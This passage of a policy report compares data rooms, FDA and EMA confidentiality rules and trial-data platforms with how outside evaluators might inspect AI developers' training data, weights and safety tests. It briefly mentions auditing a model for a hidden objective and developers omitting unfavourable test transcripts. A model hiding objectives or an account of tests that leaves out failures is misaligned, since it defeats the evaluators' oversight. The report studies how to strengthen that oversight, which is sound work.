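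In deciding how much detail a company needs, the tribunal drew on an earlier case involving the drug company Eisai. The English Court of Appeal had ruled in 2008 that NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, must give companies a working copy of its economic model because they could not test the model properly with a read-only copy. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when a developer describes how it filtered its training data but doesn't let them search the data.

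The tribunal did not object to the three-year ban on advising in price negotiations. It asked whether the hospital groups needed these particular advisers in the data room, and whether the groups could do without them in other work. Enough other experts were available, so the ban did little harm. The same test could easily lead to the opposite result for AI evaluators, because so few people can do the work.

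It also criticised the authority for signalling, after the advisers had broken their undertakings, that the breach was acceptable. If officials relax a signed undertaking by email, nobody can be sure what it still covers. An evaluator would face the same uncertainty if a contact at the developer said informally that it was fine to publish something.

### Confidentiality rings

Members of a confidentiality ring can take the confidential documents to their own offices, compare them with the rest of the case and write their response there, as long as nobody outside the ring sees the confidential parts.

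| | Data room | Confidentiality ring |
|---|---|---|
| Where advisers work | On the authority's premises | In their own offices |
| What they take away | A report or notes that officials have checked | Copies of the secret documents |
| Who keeps secrets from the client | Officials and advisers | Advisers |
| What can easily go wrong | Advisers have too little time or equipment to do the job | Someone sends a document to the wrong person |

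The European Commission's *Data rooms and confidentiality rings* describes rings in the EU as "a form of negotiated disclosure". They spare companies much of the work of redacting their documents, which makes them attractive even to the companies whose secrets are in the file.

The CMA set up both rings and data rooms, which it calls disclosure rooms, in its energy and banking investigations and generally admitted only outside advisers, as WiredGov's *CMA looks to help companies with disclosure process* reports. Participants in a CMA roundtable mostly preferred rings, because they were quicker and cheaper for everyone and let advisers choose where and when to work. They thought undertakings and professional conduct rules generally gave enough protection. The CMA has since published standard undertakings and room rules in its *Confidentiality ring and disclosure room undertakings templates*,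 so that advisers know roughly what they will have to sign.

A ring relies more on the threat of punishment than a room does, because nobody checks what its members take away. The tribunal in the hospital case noted that a lawyer who breaks an undertaking is likely to face questions of professional misconduct. British legal restrictions on disclosure also bind people who receive confidential information from the CMA, and the CMA's *Transparency and Disclosure* (2024) warns that unlawful disclosure is a criminal offence. AI evaluators have no professional body that can strike them off. A developer might still send a ring of evaluators the minutes of a release meeting, since they are short enough to remember without a copy, but sending the weights would be reckless, as the LLaMA leak showed.

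### UPS and the model it never saw

In 2012 the American delivery company UPS bid €5.16 billion for its Dutch rival TNT Express. The European Commission let UPS's outside lawyers spend two days in a data room with extracts from the internal documents of FedEx, another competitor. The Commission also discussed its statistical model of the merger's effect on prices with UPS, whose suggestions helped to improve the model. In October the Commission had provisionally found that the merger would harm competition in 29 countries. When it banned the merger on 30 January 2013, it found harm in 15, partly because the revised model predicted smaller price rises.

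But UPS had not seen the final model. The Commission settled on it on 21 November 2012 and had ten weeks to show it to UPS, according to the General Court's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2017). The model first estimated from past data how prices depended on market concentration, then predicted the merger's effect on them. The Commission measured concentration with a discrete variable, which can take only separate values, when making the estimate, but switched to a continuous variable, which can take any value in a range, for the prediction. UPS argued that economists don't normally switch measures between the two stages, and that it could not reproduce the Commission's results. The Commission replied that the final model was only marginally different from the ones it had discussed with UPS.

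The General Court found that the changes were more than negligible and annulled the ban. The Commission appealed and lost in January 2019. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice confirms that the Commission's decision prohibiting the acquisition* (2019) explains that UPS did not have to prove that the Commission would have decided differently if it had shown UPS the model. UPS only had to show that it had lost a chance, "even if that chance is slight", to defend itself better. The judges rejected a stricter test because it would have given the Commission less reason to be open about its models.

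UPS gained little from the victory. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, it had dropped the bid in early 2013, when it learned that a ban was coming, and the Commission later allowed FedEx to merge with TNT. UPS sued for compensation and finally lost in December 2023. Bloomberg reported that the judges held that the Commission's error was not the determining cause of UPS's lost profits, because UPS itself had chosen to abandon the deal. The hospital groups benefited much more from their ruling, which came before the authority had made its final decision.

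The UPS case suggests a rule for AI developers, who may keep training a model after its evaluation and then release a version the evaluators never tested. Under the UPS standard, a developer would have to show the evaluators any substantive change before relying on their results, and could not excuse itself by arguing that the change probably made no difference. Developers, who would object that they update their models constantly, would not have to disclose every update. The Court of Justice required the Commission to disclose changes to the substance of its model, not every correction, and a developer and an evaluator could agree beforehand on which changes are substantive.

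### Training data in a data room

Training data resembles the evidence that competition authorities created data rooms to handle. It is too large to memorise, the owner can't usefully redact it, and many of the questions about it have short answers. Suppose a developer says it removed dangerous virology papers before training. An evaluator could enter a data room with a list of 500 such papers, search the dataset for them and find 40. The report would give the count and the search method. The titles of the papers found would stay in the room, where the developer or a regulator could check them if either doubted the result.

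The hospital case indicates that evaluators should be able to run their own code in the room, keep full notes on the premises and come back when a first search raises further questions. Someone with the right training would have to check the output, for the same reason as in the parcel example. An evaluator who asked what share of the data came from each of a hundred websites would leave with much of the recipe, and could get the same information piece by piece through searches that each looked innocent.

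The data room would be less useful for checking whether the developer trained the model on the dataset on the laptop. An evaluator can search the dataset to see what it contains, but can't afford to repeat the training run, whereas an economist can repeat the Commission's regression in minutes.

It matters who runs the data room. In a competition case, the secrets belong to one company, the visitors work for another, and an authority runs the room. The authority is not impartial, since it made the accusations, and it may not welcome an economist's criticism of its regression. But it has no commercial use for the secrets, and it obtained them under legal powers. An AI developer that hosted its own data room would select the data, could watch what the evaluators searched for, and would decide what they could take away. An independent host could avoid most of these problems, but it would need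 the developer's trust and enough storage and computing power for the dataset.

Competition cases also start from a defined question. Because the statement of objections sets out what the Commission thinks is wrong, officials can judge which data the advisers need, and the advisers know what they have to answer. Some AI evaluations are like this, including the search for virology papers. But the teams in the auditing game did not know what hidden objective they were looking for, and a developer that demanded a reason for every search could have stopped them early. For open-ended work, agreeing on a number of days in the room would make more sense than agreeing on a list of permitted searches.

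Finally, a court can rule that access was inadequate. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3 (a) of the ICN Framework*, which describes its procedures for an international network of competition authorities, states that EU judges can review all of its competition decisions. The Commission has to take this review seriously because it can lose a whole case by failing to disclose an economic model. A voluntary AI evaluation usually has no such judge, though one might become available if a public authority with legal powers over AI models, such as the Commission, were involved. Even the tribunal that took 15 days to deal with the hospital data room would have been too slow for the evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted a week.

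A contract could fill part of the gap by naming an arbitrator who, like a Hearing Officer, could order more access within a day or two. The arbitrator would need a way to enforce such orders, and the UPS judgment offers a model. A developer that refused to show the evaluators the evidence for a safety claim would lose the right to cite their evaluation in support of that claim.

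## How drug regulators hold and check companies' secret files

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a copy of almost everything it knows about the drug, including how to make it. The FDA keeps the copy, and its own employees check the company's claims against it. They don't have to book time in a data room or negotiate over each document, and the company can't stop cooperating without giving up on selling the drug.

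### What the FDA does with the data

A company normally needs the FDA's permission to test an unapproved drug on people in the United States. The agency therefore knows which American trials took place, and would notice if the company left one that went badly out of its application for approval. The application contains a report on each trial and the data on every patient, identified by a code instead of a name.

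For trials begun since December 2016, these data must follow a format developed by CDISC, a non-profit standards body. One set of files records what happened to each patient, with a row for every dose, blood test or side effect. A second set holds what the company calculated from the first, such as whether a patient counts as improved. The FDA also asks for the code behind the main analyses. Since every company uses the same layout, an FDA statistician can quickly trace a result back to the patient data behind it.

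FDA statisticians repeat the company's analysis and then change its assumptions. Suppose a company gives 200 patients a drug and another 200 a placebo. Side effects make 50 people in the drug group drop out, and 10 leave the placebo group. Among those who finish, 90 of 150 improve on the drug (60%) and 86 of 190 improve on the placebo (45%), so the company reports a benefit of 15 percentage points. A statistician might count everyone who dropped out as a failure. The rates would then be 90 of 200 (45%) and 86 of 200 (43%), a benefit of only two points. In a real trial, the right correction depends on when each patient left and how they were doing at the time, which only the individual records show.

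The FDA's trial data sometimes contradict what doctors have read. In 2000 the medical journal JAMA published the first six months of results from a trial called CLASS, in which the painkiller celecoxib seemed easier on the stomach than two older drugs. The FDA had the data for the whole trial, and its reviewers found no significant advantage in serious ulcer complications over the full period.

AI developers' safety tests produce similar records, typically a transcript of each attempt the model made at a task. A developer could leave out attempts in which the software crashed or time ran out, much as the invented drug company left out its dropouts. An authority that received every transcript in a standard format could rescore them without the model's weights or training data. This may be the easiest part of drug regulation to copy.

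A company could invent its records, so the FDA sends inspectors to some of the hospitals that ran a trial to compare patients' medical files with the data in the application. An AI authority could repeat a random sample of the developer's tests on the model.

### What factory inspectors can't ask for

The application also describes the drug's ingredients, each step of production and the tests that every batch must pass. FDA inspectors can enter the factory at any reasonable time to check that it works as described, after showing their credentials and a written notice. At a prescription drug factory, they can examine records, processes and equipment. A company that refuses them entry commits an offence, and the drugs it makes there legally count as adulterated, so it can't sell them.

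Section 374 of title 21 of the U.S. Code puts some kinds of information out of the inspectors' reach:

- financial data
- sales data, except for shipments
- prices
- personnel data, except for the qualifications of technical and professional staff
- research data, except for data on new drugs and certain other products that companies must report on anyway.

These limits barely hinder the FDA, because it can judge whether a factory is clean without knowing what the drug sells for. They also stop the agency from seeing prices, which cause so much trouble in mergers.

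The same list would suit AI less well. An inspector might need financial data to check whether a developer used the computing power it had promised for safety tests, and personnel data to check whether an employee who objected to a release lost their job. The exception for research would matter most, because developers use some models internally for months before releasing them and might call any unreleased model "research". A law based on section 374 would have to explicitly allow inspectors to examine such models.

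### Relying on a file you can't read

Drug companies often buy their active ingredients from suppliers who have secret processes of their own. A supplier may sell to several competitors and not want any of them to know how it makes the ingredient, yet the FDA can't approve a drug without knowing. The solution is the drug master file, which lets a company rely on material "without disclosing to that party the contents", as FDA's *Drug Master Files*, the agency's guideline, puts it. It works like this:

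1. The supplier sends a description of its process to the FDA, which stores it without approving or rejecting it.
2. When a customer wants to use the ingredient, the supplier writes a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file for that customer's application.
3. The customer puts a copy of the letter in its application.
4. The FDA reads the file as part of its review. If it finds a fault, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only the general subject.
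5. Before the supplier changes anything in the file, it must notify every customer who relies on it.

No law requires suppliers to file. If one does, the FDA can't open the file for a review until the agency has the supplier's letter of authorization, according to FDA slides. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Drug master files*, also requires the supplier to keep a list of who may rely on which parts of the file, and allows the supplier to restrict a customer to particular drugs.

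An AI data supplier could use the same arrangement. For example, a company that sells filtered scientific text to several developers might consider its filtering method a trade secret. It could file a description of its sources and filter with an authority, which would check whether the filter removes dangerous virology papers. Each developer could then cite the file when explaining what its model had learned. The method would stay hidden from the developers, who could become the supplier's competitors if they learned to filter the text themselves. The authority could inspect the dataset at the supplier's offices, so it would not need to store a copy.

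A model developer could also submit a master file. Many companies build products on a frontier model but cannot see its weights, its training data or most of its developer's tests. If a hospital software company had to prove its product was safe, the model's developer could file the missing information once and write a letter for each customer. The FDA already accepts master files for medical devices as well as drugs, so medical software would be a sensible place to try this.

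The FDA limits how far a company may rely on a file it can't read. Biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, come from living cells, and small changes in production can alter them in ways that tests on the finished product miss. The agency therefore wants the company that sells a biological product to know and control how it is made. FDA's *Biologics License Applications and Master Files*, a 2024 rule, generally stops applicants from using a master file for the active substance, except for certain older products.

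A language model is more like a vaccine than a simple chemical in that its developer can't fully predict how a change in training will affect its behaviour, and may not catch the effect in tests. So a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and sells the result probably shouldn't be able to answer every safety question with a letter from the original developer.

Few AI developers would file voluntarily, either. A drug supplier files because its customers can't get approval without the file and would otherwise buy from another supplier. Nobody will ask an AI developer for the letter unless an AI product needs approval or a large buyer insists on similar evidence.

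### The law that protects the files

Companies hand over their secrets partly because American law forbids officials to reveal them. Two criminal laws do most of this work.

| | 21 U.S.C. 331(j) | Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can break it | Anyone | Federal officers and employees, with a few additions |
| What it protects | Methods and processes that are trade secrets, obtained through drug applications, inspections and similar powers | Trade secrets, processes and operations, and a company's confidential figures, such as income and losses |
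| What it forbids | Revealing the secret, or using it for one's own advantage | Revealing the information without legal authority |
| Maximum prison term | One year, or three for a repeat offence or intent to defraud | One year |
| Other penalties | A fine | A fine and loss of the job |

The penalties in the U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* are modest compared with the value of a successful drug, but they apply to individuals, whom the evaluator agreements discussed so far mostly can't penalize. A prosecutor must prove that the person was a federal officer or employee, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, a section of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Someone who leaves the government and discloses a secret a month later could therefore argue that the act no longer applies to them. Section 331(j) avoids this problem by covering "any person", but it protects only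 methods and processes.

Companies also risk disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. Its fourth exemption allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by ruling that information can be confidential if its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, even if publication would not cause substantial competitive harm.

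An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 20.61, defines a trade secret as a "commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that is used to make a product and results from innovation or substantial effort. An AI training method would fit this definition easily, and weights probably would too. Safety test results would not, because they are not used to make the model, but a developer could still claim them as confidential commercial information.

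The regulation also gives companies a chance to object when someone requests their records. According to *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026), a post by two lawyers on a blog about the FDA, the agency tells the company what it intends to release, and the company can explain why some of it should stay secret. If they can't agree, the agency decides, but it waits a few days so that the company can ask a court to block the release.

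This would be a good procedure for an AI evaluator's report. The developer could see the draft and object to particular passages, but it would have to give reasons and could not delete passages itself. An independent party would have to take the agency's place.

### Borrowing experts for a few weeks a year

The FDA also consults people outside the government, such as professors of medicine who sit on its advisory committees. It generally appoints them as special government employees, a status for people who work for the government no more than 130 days in any 365. While they serve, the Trade Secrets Act treats them as federal employees, so a professor who reveals a company's manufacturing process can be imprisoned, as an FDA chemist can.

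The advisers must also report their financial interests to the FDA. They commit a crime if they take part in a matter that affects their own finances or those of their employer, unless the agency grants a waiver because its need for their expertise outweighs the conflict of interest. The committees do most of their work in public, but the FDA can close part of a meeting to discuss trade secrets.

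An AI authority with similar powers could appoint an evaluator from METR for a month to examine a developer's training methods. This would give the authority expertise it can't afford to employ all year, and would bind the evaluator by criminal law as well as a private contract. The conflict rules would cause more difficulty, because many qualified people own shares in a developer or have a job offer from one, and an authority that granted waivers freely would soon lose the developers' trust.

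Dismissal is also a weak threat to someone who does the job for four weeks a year, so the authority would need another sanction, such as a ban on later work in the industry.

### The rejection letters

When the FDA can't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the faults. For decades it kept these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug. Under its regulations, even the existence of an unapproved application was normally secret until the company revealed it. Patients and investors therefore learned about a rejection only if the company disclosed it.

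Companies publicly disclosed few of the FDA's reasons for rejecting their drugs. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 rejection letters with the press releases that followed. The press releases mentioned 93 of the agency's 687 reasons for refusing approval, according to *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 opinion column in Life Science Leader. Companies did not mention the FDA's requests for new safety or efficacy trials about 40% of the time.

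In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. This changed little because, as *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out, most of the letters were already public. The bigger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. The FDA's releases first revealed the existence of roughly two dozen applications, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

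The agency still removed trade secrets. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, found that the agency left most of the clinical and statistical faults visible but blacked out most of the manufacturing faults.

In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition against the policy for an unnamed drug company. The firm counted 127 letters on unapproved drugs, at least 36 of them about applications that nobody had previously disclosed. Dickos and Butler report that the firm argued competitors could use the letters as a free guide to avoiding expensive mistakes. The FDA considered this a benefit of the policy. The firm also demanded that companies get the same chance to object as under 21 CFR 20.61, since the FDA had been choosing the redactions alone.

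The agency has since struggled to settle on a policy. It paused publication in April and resumed in July, Fierce Biotech reported. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency also planned a rule to end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. In early October, the agency set out its plans for greater openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). By 12 November it appeared to have paused publication again, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

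A company that filed a drug application in 2024 had good reason to expect that a rejection would stay private, but a new commissioner changed that without first consulting the industry. AI developers could conclude that giving an authority their secrets means trusting its future officials as well as its present ones, unless the law fixes what those officials may publish.

But the FDA's rule, which lets the public see what is wrong with a product and protects the details of how to make it, is a reasonable one for AI. It would mean publishing the finding that a model helps with cyberattacks and withholding the training method. The rule needs an exception for faults that are dangerous to describe. A letter saying that a drug trial was too small doesn't help anyone hurt a patient, but a precise description of a way past a model's safeguards would give people instructions for bypassing them.

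Redaction also takes a lot of work. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, considered publishing the letters but decided against it. He later wrote that the obstacle was the staff time needed to redact them, not the industry's objections.

### A chemist who traded on approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA, used the agency's internal system for tracking drug applications to learn of decisions before the public did, then traded the companies' shares. The SEC (2011), which polices American securities markets, alleged that he traded ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies, making or saving more than $3.6 million.

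Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and to making false statements by leaving the profits off his required financial disclosure forms, according to the Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist Pleads Guilty to Using Insider Information*. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, and he had to forfeit $3.7 million, according to the department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to 60 Months in Prison for Insider Trading*.

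The secrecy laws would have been a poor fit for his conduct. The Trade Secrets Act punishes disclosure, and he kept the information to himself. Section 331(j) forbids using a secret for one's own advantage, but it covers manufacturing methods, not approval decisions. Securities law covered what he did, and it allowed a much longer sentence than either secrecy law did for a first offence.

He needed only to know that the FDA would approve a drug, without having to steal a file. An AI evaluator who knows that a listed company's next model has failed a safety test could likewise trade on that knowledge alone. The remedy is to restrict which investments evaluators may own and to check their trades, measures that a confidentiality agreement may easily leave out.

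The FDA also debarred Liang, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug and device regulation. Debarment stops a person from providing services to any company with an approved or pending drug application. A company that knowingly employs a debarred person can face a fine of up to $1 million. AI evaluation lacks a penalty like this, one that still applies when a person changes jobs and gives the new employer a reason to care. Such a penalty requires a public authority and companies that depend on its approval.

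### The theft of vaccine documents in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020 when it announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Pfizer and BioNTech said that the attackers had accessed documents about their vaccine on an EMA server, and Moderna later said that the attackers had accessed some of its documents too. Pfizer's and BioNTech's own systems were not involved. The attackers reached copies that the two companies had given the EMA, as the law required.

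In January 2021 some of the stolen material appeared online. It included internal emails from November 2020 in which officials discussed problems with the Pfizer vaccine. One problem was that commercial batches had a lower proportion of intact RNA than the batches used in trials. The EMA said someone had altered some of the emails before publishing them, in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The agency then had to explain which parts were misleading while most of the genuine file remained confidential.

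The review continued after the theft, and the EU authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 21 December 2020. The stolen files alone were not enough to produce the vaccine, which also takes specialised equipment, scarce ingredients and a great deal of practice.

### Should an authority hold a copy of the weights?

If a drug company's manufacturing file leaks, the company may still have patents on the drug, and any competitor that wants to sell a copy must apply to the same regulator. But AI model weights stolen from an authority's server would be ready to use, and patents would not help the developer much. The developer would lose most of what it was protecting, and the public would also be at risk if the model could help someone build a weapon.

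Each extra copy of a model's weights adds to the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer and an independent 5% chance of stealing them from an authority. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or about 10%. If five countries each required a copy, it would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. An authority would also hold the weights of every developer it supervised, so a single break-in could expose them all.

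An authority with excellent security could lower these figures and might protect the weights better than a careless developer does. But the developer would still have its own copy, so the authority's copy could only add to the risk.

For most purposes the authority doesn't need a copy of the model's weights. It could store a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. If the developer had to keep the original file, inspectors could visit, calculate the hash again and confirm that they were testing the model the developer had released. The FDA similarly inspects drug factories on site.

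Short secrets, such as a training method, are harder to handle. An authority can't judge the method from its hash, so somebody has to read a description of it. The description can be brief, and officials could keep it on a computer with no network connection, which would have made a theft like the EMA's much more difficult. Officials would still remember what they read, but criminal law protects the developer against that risk better than a clean team agreement could.

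### Who would read the files?

The FDA depends on thousands of scientists who can understand what companies send. Companies help pay for them through fees, including more than $4 million for a new drug application that includes clinical data. Even so, the agency has trouble keeping enough staff. Its drug centre lost a net 1,093 employees in the 2025 fiscal year and its biologics centre lost 224, according to *2025 Reshaped the FDA. What Will 2026 Hold?*, an opinion piece in BioSpace. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026.

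An AI authority would also have to compete for staff with the companies it inspects. Governments have begun to build their own testing bodies. If nobody at such a body can understand a training method, filing it there creates a risk of theft without making anyone safer.

Drug regulators' pace would also be too slow for frontier models. The FDA's standard review of an entirely new drug takes about a year, including the initial check that the application is complete. That wait is tolerable because drugs stay on the market for decades. But a frontier developer may release several models in a year, so an AI authority that took that long would mostly be reviewing models that customers no longer used. It would do better to review things that change slowly, such as a developer's testing procedures or a supplier's data filter, and leave each new model to a faster evaluation.

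Private evaluators could do some of that work while the criminal law still protected companies' secrets. The FDA's governing statute already lets it share confidential files with contractors who need them for its work, if they take the security precautions it prescribes. Congress has also extended the Trade Secrets Act to employees of private companies on loan to an agency under one exchange programme, and for them the Act still applies after the loan ends. A similar law for AI could bind evaluators for life, whoever employed them. It would also have to state which findings they may report to the authority or the public without the developer's permission. Otherwise, an evaluator who found a serious problem might stay silent for fear of prison.

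## How outside researchers get access to drug trial data

The FDA's statisticians can redo a drug company's analysis, but doctors and patients have to trust the result unless outsiders can examine the evidence too. Outside researchers can read trial reports that a regulator publishes with confidential details blacked out, or apply to analyse patients' records on a secure platform. The FDA has also developed a way to study drugs already on the market, in which insurers and hospitals run a program on the health records they hold and send back only the totals.

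### Publishing with the secrets blacked out

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator, began publishing companies' clinical reports in October 2016 under its Policy 0070. It publishes a report on each trial, the protocol (the plan written before the trial began), a blank copy of the form for recording a patient's data, and the statistical methods, according to the EMA's *Clinical data publication*. Anyone with an account can read these on screen or download them. The policy does not cover the part of an application that describes how to make the drug.

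The European Medicines Agency's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025) describes the procedure, which for a new drug works like this:

1. The EMA sends the company a list of the documents it expects to publish. The company has 14 days to object, giving page numbers and reasons.
2. The company submits copies marked with the redactions it wants, at the latest 30 days after the EMA's scientific committee gives its opinion on the drug. It must justify each commercial redaction and explain how it has disguised the patients.
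3. The EMA decides which commercial redactions to accept. It comments on the disguising of patients but does not formally approve it.
4. The company submits a final version, which the EMA publishes within 120 days of the committee's opinion.

Light blue boxes cover personal details and black boxes cover commercial secrets, so readers can see how much was removed and why. Companies have to remove what would identify a patient who suffered a side effect, but they have to leave the side effect visible, so they normally can't redact the patient's whole account.

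The EMA defines commercially confidential information as non-public information whose disclosure may harm its owner's economic interest or competitive position, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*. That definition alone would let a company hide almost any bad result, since disclosing a failed trial harms its competitive position. The EMA prevents this by generally excluding clinical data from the definition. Pharmaceutical Executive's *EMA States Position on Confidential Information* quotes the agency as saying that "the overwhelming majority of data in clinical reports is not commercially confidential".

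The agency has applied this strictly. In the policy's early years it rejected most of the commercial redactions that companies proposed, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. An official at the drug company Janssen advised others that the safest way to protect a secret was to leave it out of the report. An AI developer that expected publication would have the same reason to leave secrets out, and could write much thinner safety reports unless an authority specified their contents.

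After suspending most publication for several years, the EMA resumed it for new active substances that received an opinion in or after September 2023. Since May 2025 the policy has covered all new drugs, new forms of existing drugs and new uses for them, but not generics or close copies of biological drugs. It also covers withdrawn applications, so a company can't hide a failed trial by withdrawing its application. In 2025 the agency published 2.4 million pages from 92 applications, an average of about 26,500 pages each (European Medicines Agency, 2026).

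### Who has to prove that a document is secret

People can also ask the European Medicines Agency for particular documents under the EU's 2001 regulation on public access. The agency received 732 such requests in 2025. Drug companies made 336 of them and academics made 137, so firms have some reason to worry about competitors reading their files.

Two companies took that worry to court. After requests from competitors, the EMA decided in November 2015 to release redacted versions of a clinical study report on PTC Therapeutics' drug Translarna and toxicology reports on a veterinary drug from MSD. The companies argued that the agency should have presumed each report confidential as a whole.

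They lost in the General Court in 2018 and in the Court of Justice in January 2020. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), the agency may presume that a category of documents is confidential, but it may also examine each document and decide passage by passage. A company that objects must identify the passages and explain how their release would harm it. A general warning that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. It must give its reasons before the agency decides, and the judges accepted that witness statements produced afterwards were irrelevant.

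The Court disagreed with its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). The rulings concern requests for documents, not Policy 0070, but a company fighting a redaction decision under the policy would probably also have to give specific reasons.

The FDA's procedure for objections suggests that a developer should give reasons for each passage it wants removed from an evaluator's report. The Court's rulings suggest adding a deadline, after which the evaluator could publish everything else.

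The EMA's way of handling a lawsuit would need more adjustment for AI models. If a company asks the courts for an urgent order, the agency publishes the report with the disputed passages still hidden, and restores them only if the company loses. This makes sense for drugs, because a published secret can't be taken back and the drug will still be on sale when the case ends. But an AI developer could keep an unwelcome finding hidden for a model's whole commercial life by disputing it, so an arbitrator would have to rule on redactions as quickly as on access.

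### Applying to use a secure platform

The published reports don't contain each patient's full records, and Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* suggests that the EMA is unlikely to publish those soon. Removing a patient's name may not hide who they are, because someone who knows their age, hospital and illness could still recognise them. Researchers who want to redo a calculation therefore usually apply to a platform that lets approved people use the records under supervision.

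The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, founded in 2013, is one such platform. It lists more than 500 trials and decides on applications independently of the companies that supply the data, according to the Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. Vivli, a larger platform, normally puts a request through up to three checks. Its staff check that the form is complete and the team includes a qualified statistician. The company or university that owns the data checks whether it can supply them. An independent panel or scientific committee then judges the merits of the research.

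Successful applicants take a training course and sign a contract. Vivli will not negotiate the wording with them, because it has already done so with the organisations that supply the data. The data's owner then anonymises and uploads the data, if it hasn't already. The researchers analyse them in a remote workspace with common statistical software, and can ask to bring in their own programs and data. Vivli's *How to Access Data for Analysis and Publication Process* explains that researchers may download some studies, but can use others only inside the workspace.

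By 1 October 2026 Vivli offered 8,711 studies from 59 contributors, and research on its data had led to 646 publications. It had received 2,233 requests for data, and counted 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied and 865 as withdrawn by the researchers, though some requests apparently appear under more than one heading. Some researchers no doubt withdrew simply because their plans changed, but withdrawals were three times as common as denials, so the refusal rate alone makes access look easier than it is.

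Several drug companies share trial data through ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com. Researchers get access for 12 months, or up to 24 if the company agrees, according to the site's help page *Access to Data*. The site's contract limits them to the analyses in their approved proposal unless the company agrees in writing to more. They must also give the company a copy of the manuscript. Some companies may review it before publication, according to the site's *Data Sharing Agreement* page.

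A fixed proposal keeps researchers from trying hundreds of analyses and reporting only the one that worked. But it would suit open-ended AI evaluations poorly, as would a list of permitted searches in a data room.

### What the re-analysis of Study 329 found

In the 1990s the drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on adolescents with major depression. The trial, Study 329, randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo for eight weeks. A 2001 journal article declared paroxetine "generally well tolerated and effective" (Doshi 2015, *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment*). In 2002 an FDA reviewer correctly called the trial a failure, but many of the people prescribing paroxetine did not know it had failed. Doctors wrote more than two million prescriptions for the drug for American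 children and adolescents that year, according to New York's attorney general.

In 2013 a group of researchers asked GSK to correct the record. When it didn't, some of them set out to do so themselves, and GSK approved their analysis plan in about five weeks. The company had reason to look cooperative, because in 2012 it had pleaded guilty in the United States to charges that included promoting paroxetine for children.

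For *Restoring Study 329* (2015), Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues used three kinds of material from GSK. The company had already posted its long report on the trial online, including lists of each patient's side effects. It gave the team access to the patients' data through a remote computer system run by the software company SAS. After further negotiation, it also provided about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which the doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

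| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 93 | 95 | 87 |
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 points | 9.0 points | 9.1 points |
| Patients who responded | 67% | 59% | 55% |
| Suicidal or self-harming patients in the 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same in the company's own report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same in the re-analysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Paroxetine beat the placebo by 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 52. The protocol had set four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and the differences between the three groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). Le Noury and colleagues concluded that paroxetine did not work in this trial and increased serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

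The company had calculated the depression scores correctly, but the article's claim of success rested on four other measures that the protocol didn't mention. According to the company's report, these measures came from an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never received it. AI evaluators also need dated records, because a developer could look at the results before choosing which safety tests to report.

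The count of suicidal patients rose partly because the company had filed many such cases under "emotional lability", a label that could cover an ordinary change of mood. The new count also included events while patients were coming off the drug. One of the four cases on imipramine and one of the two on placebo were only possible cases, and Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that others might classify some patients differently.

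Two of the researchers had also worked against GSK in lawsuits over its drugs, one as an expert witness and the other as a paid consultant to a law firm. The team guarded against bias by classifying side effects without knowing which drug the patient had taken, and published its data so that others could check the work. GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected its authors' honest views. The journal that published the article added an expression of concern only in 2025, after a critic sued the publisher, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

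### A thousand hours at the periscope

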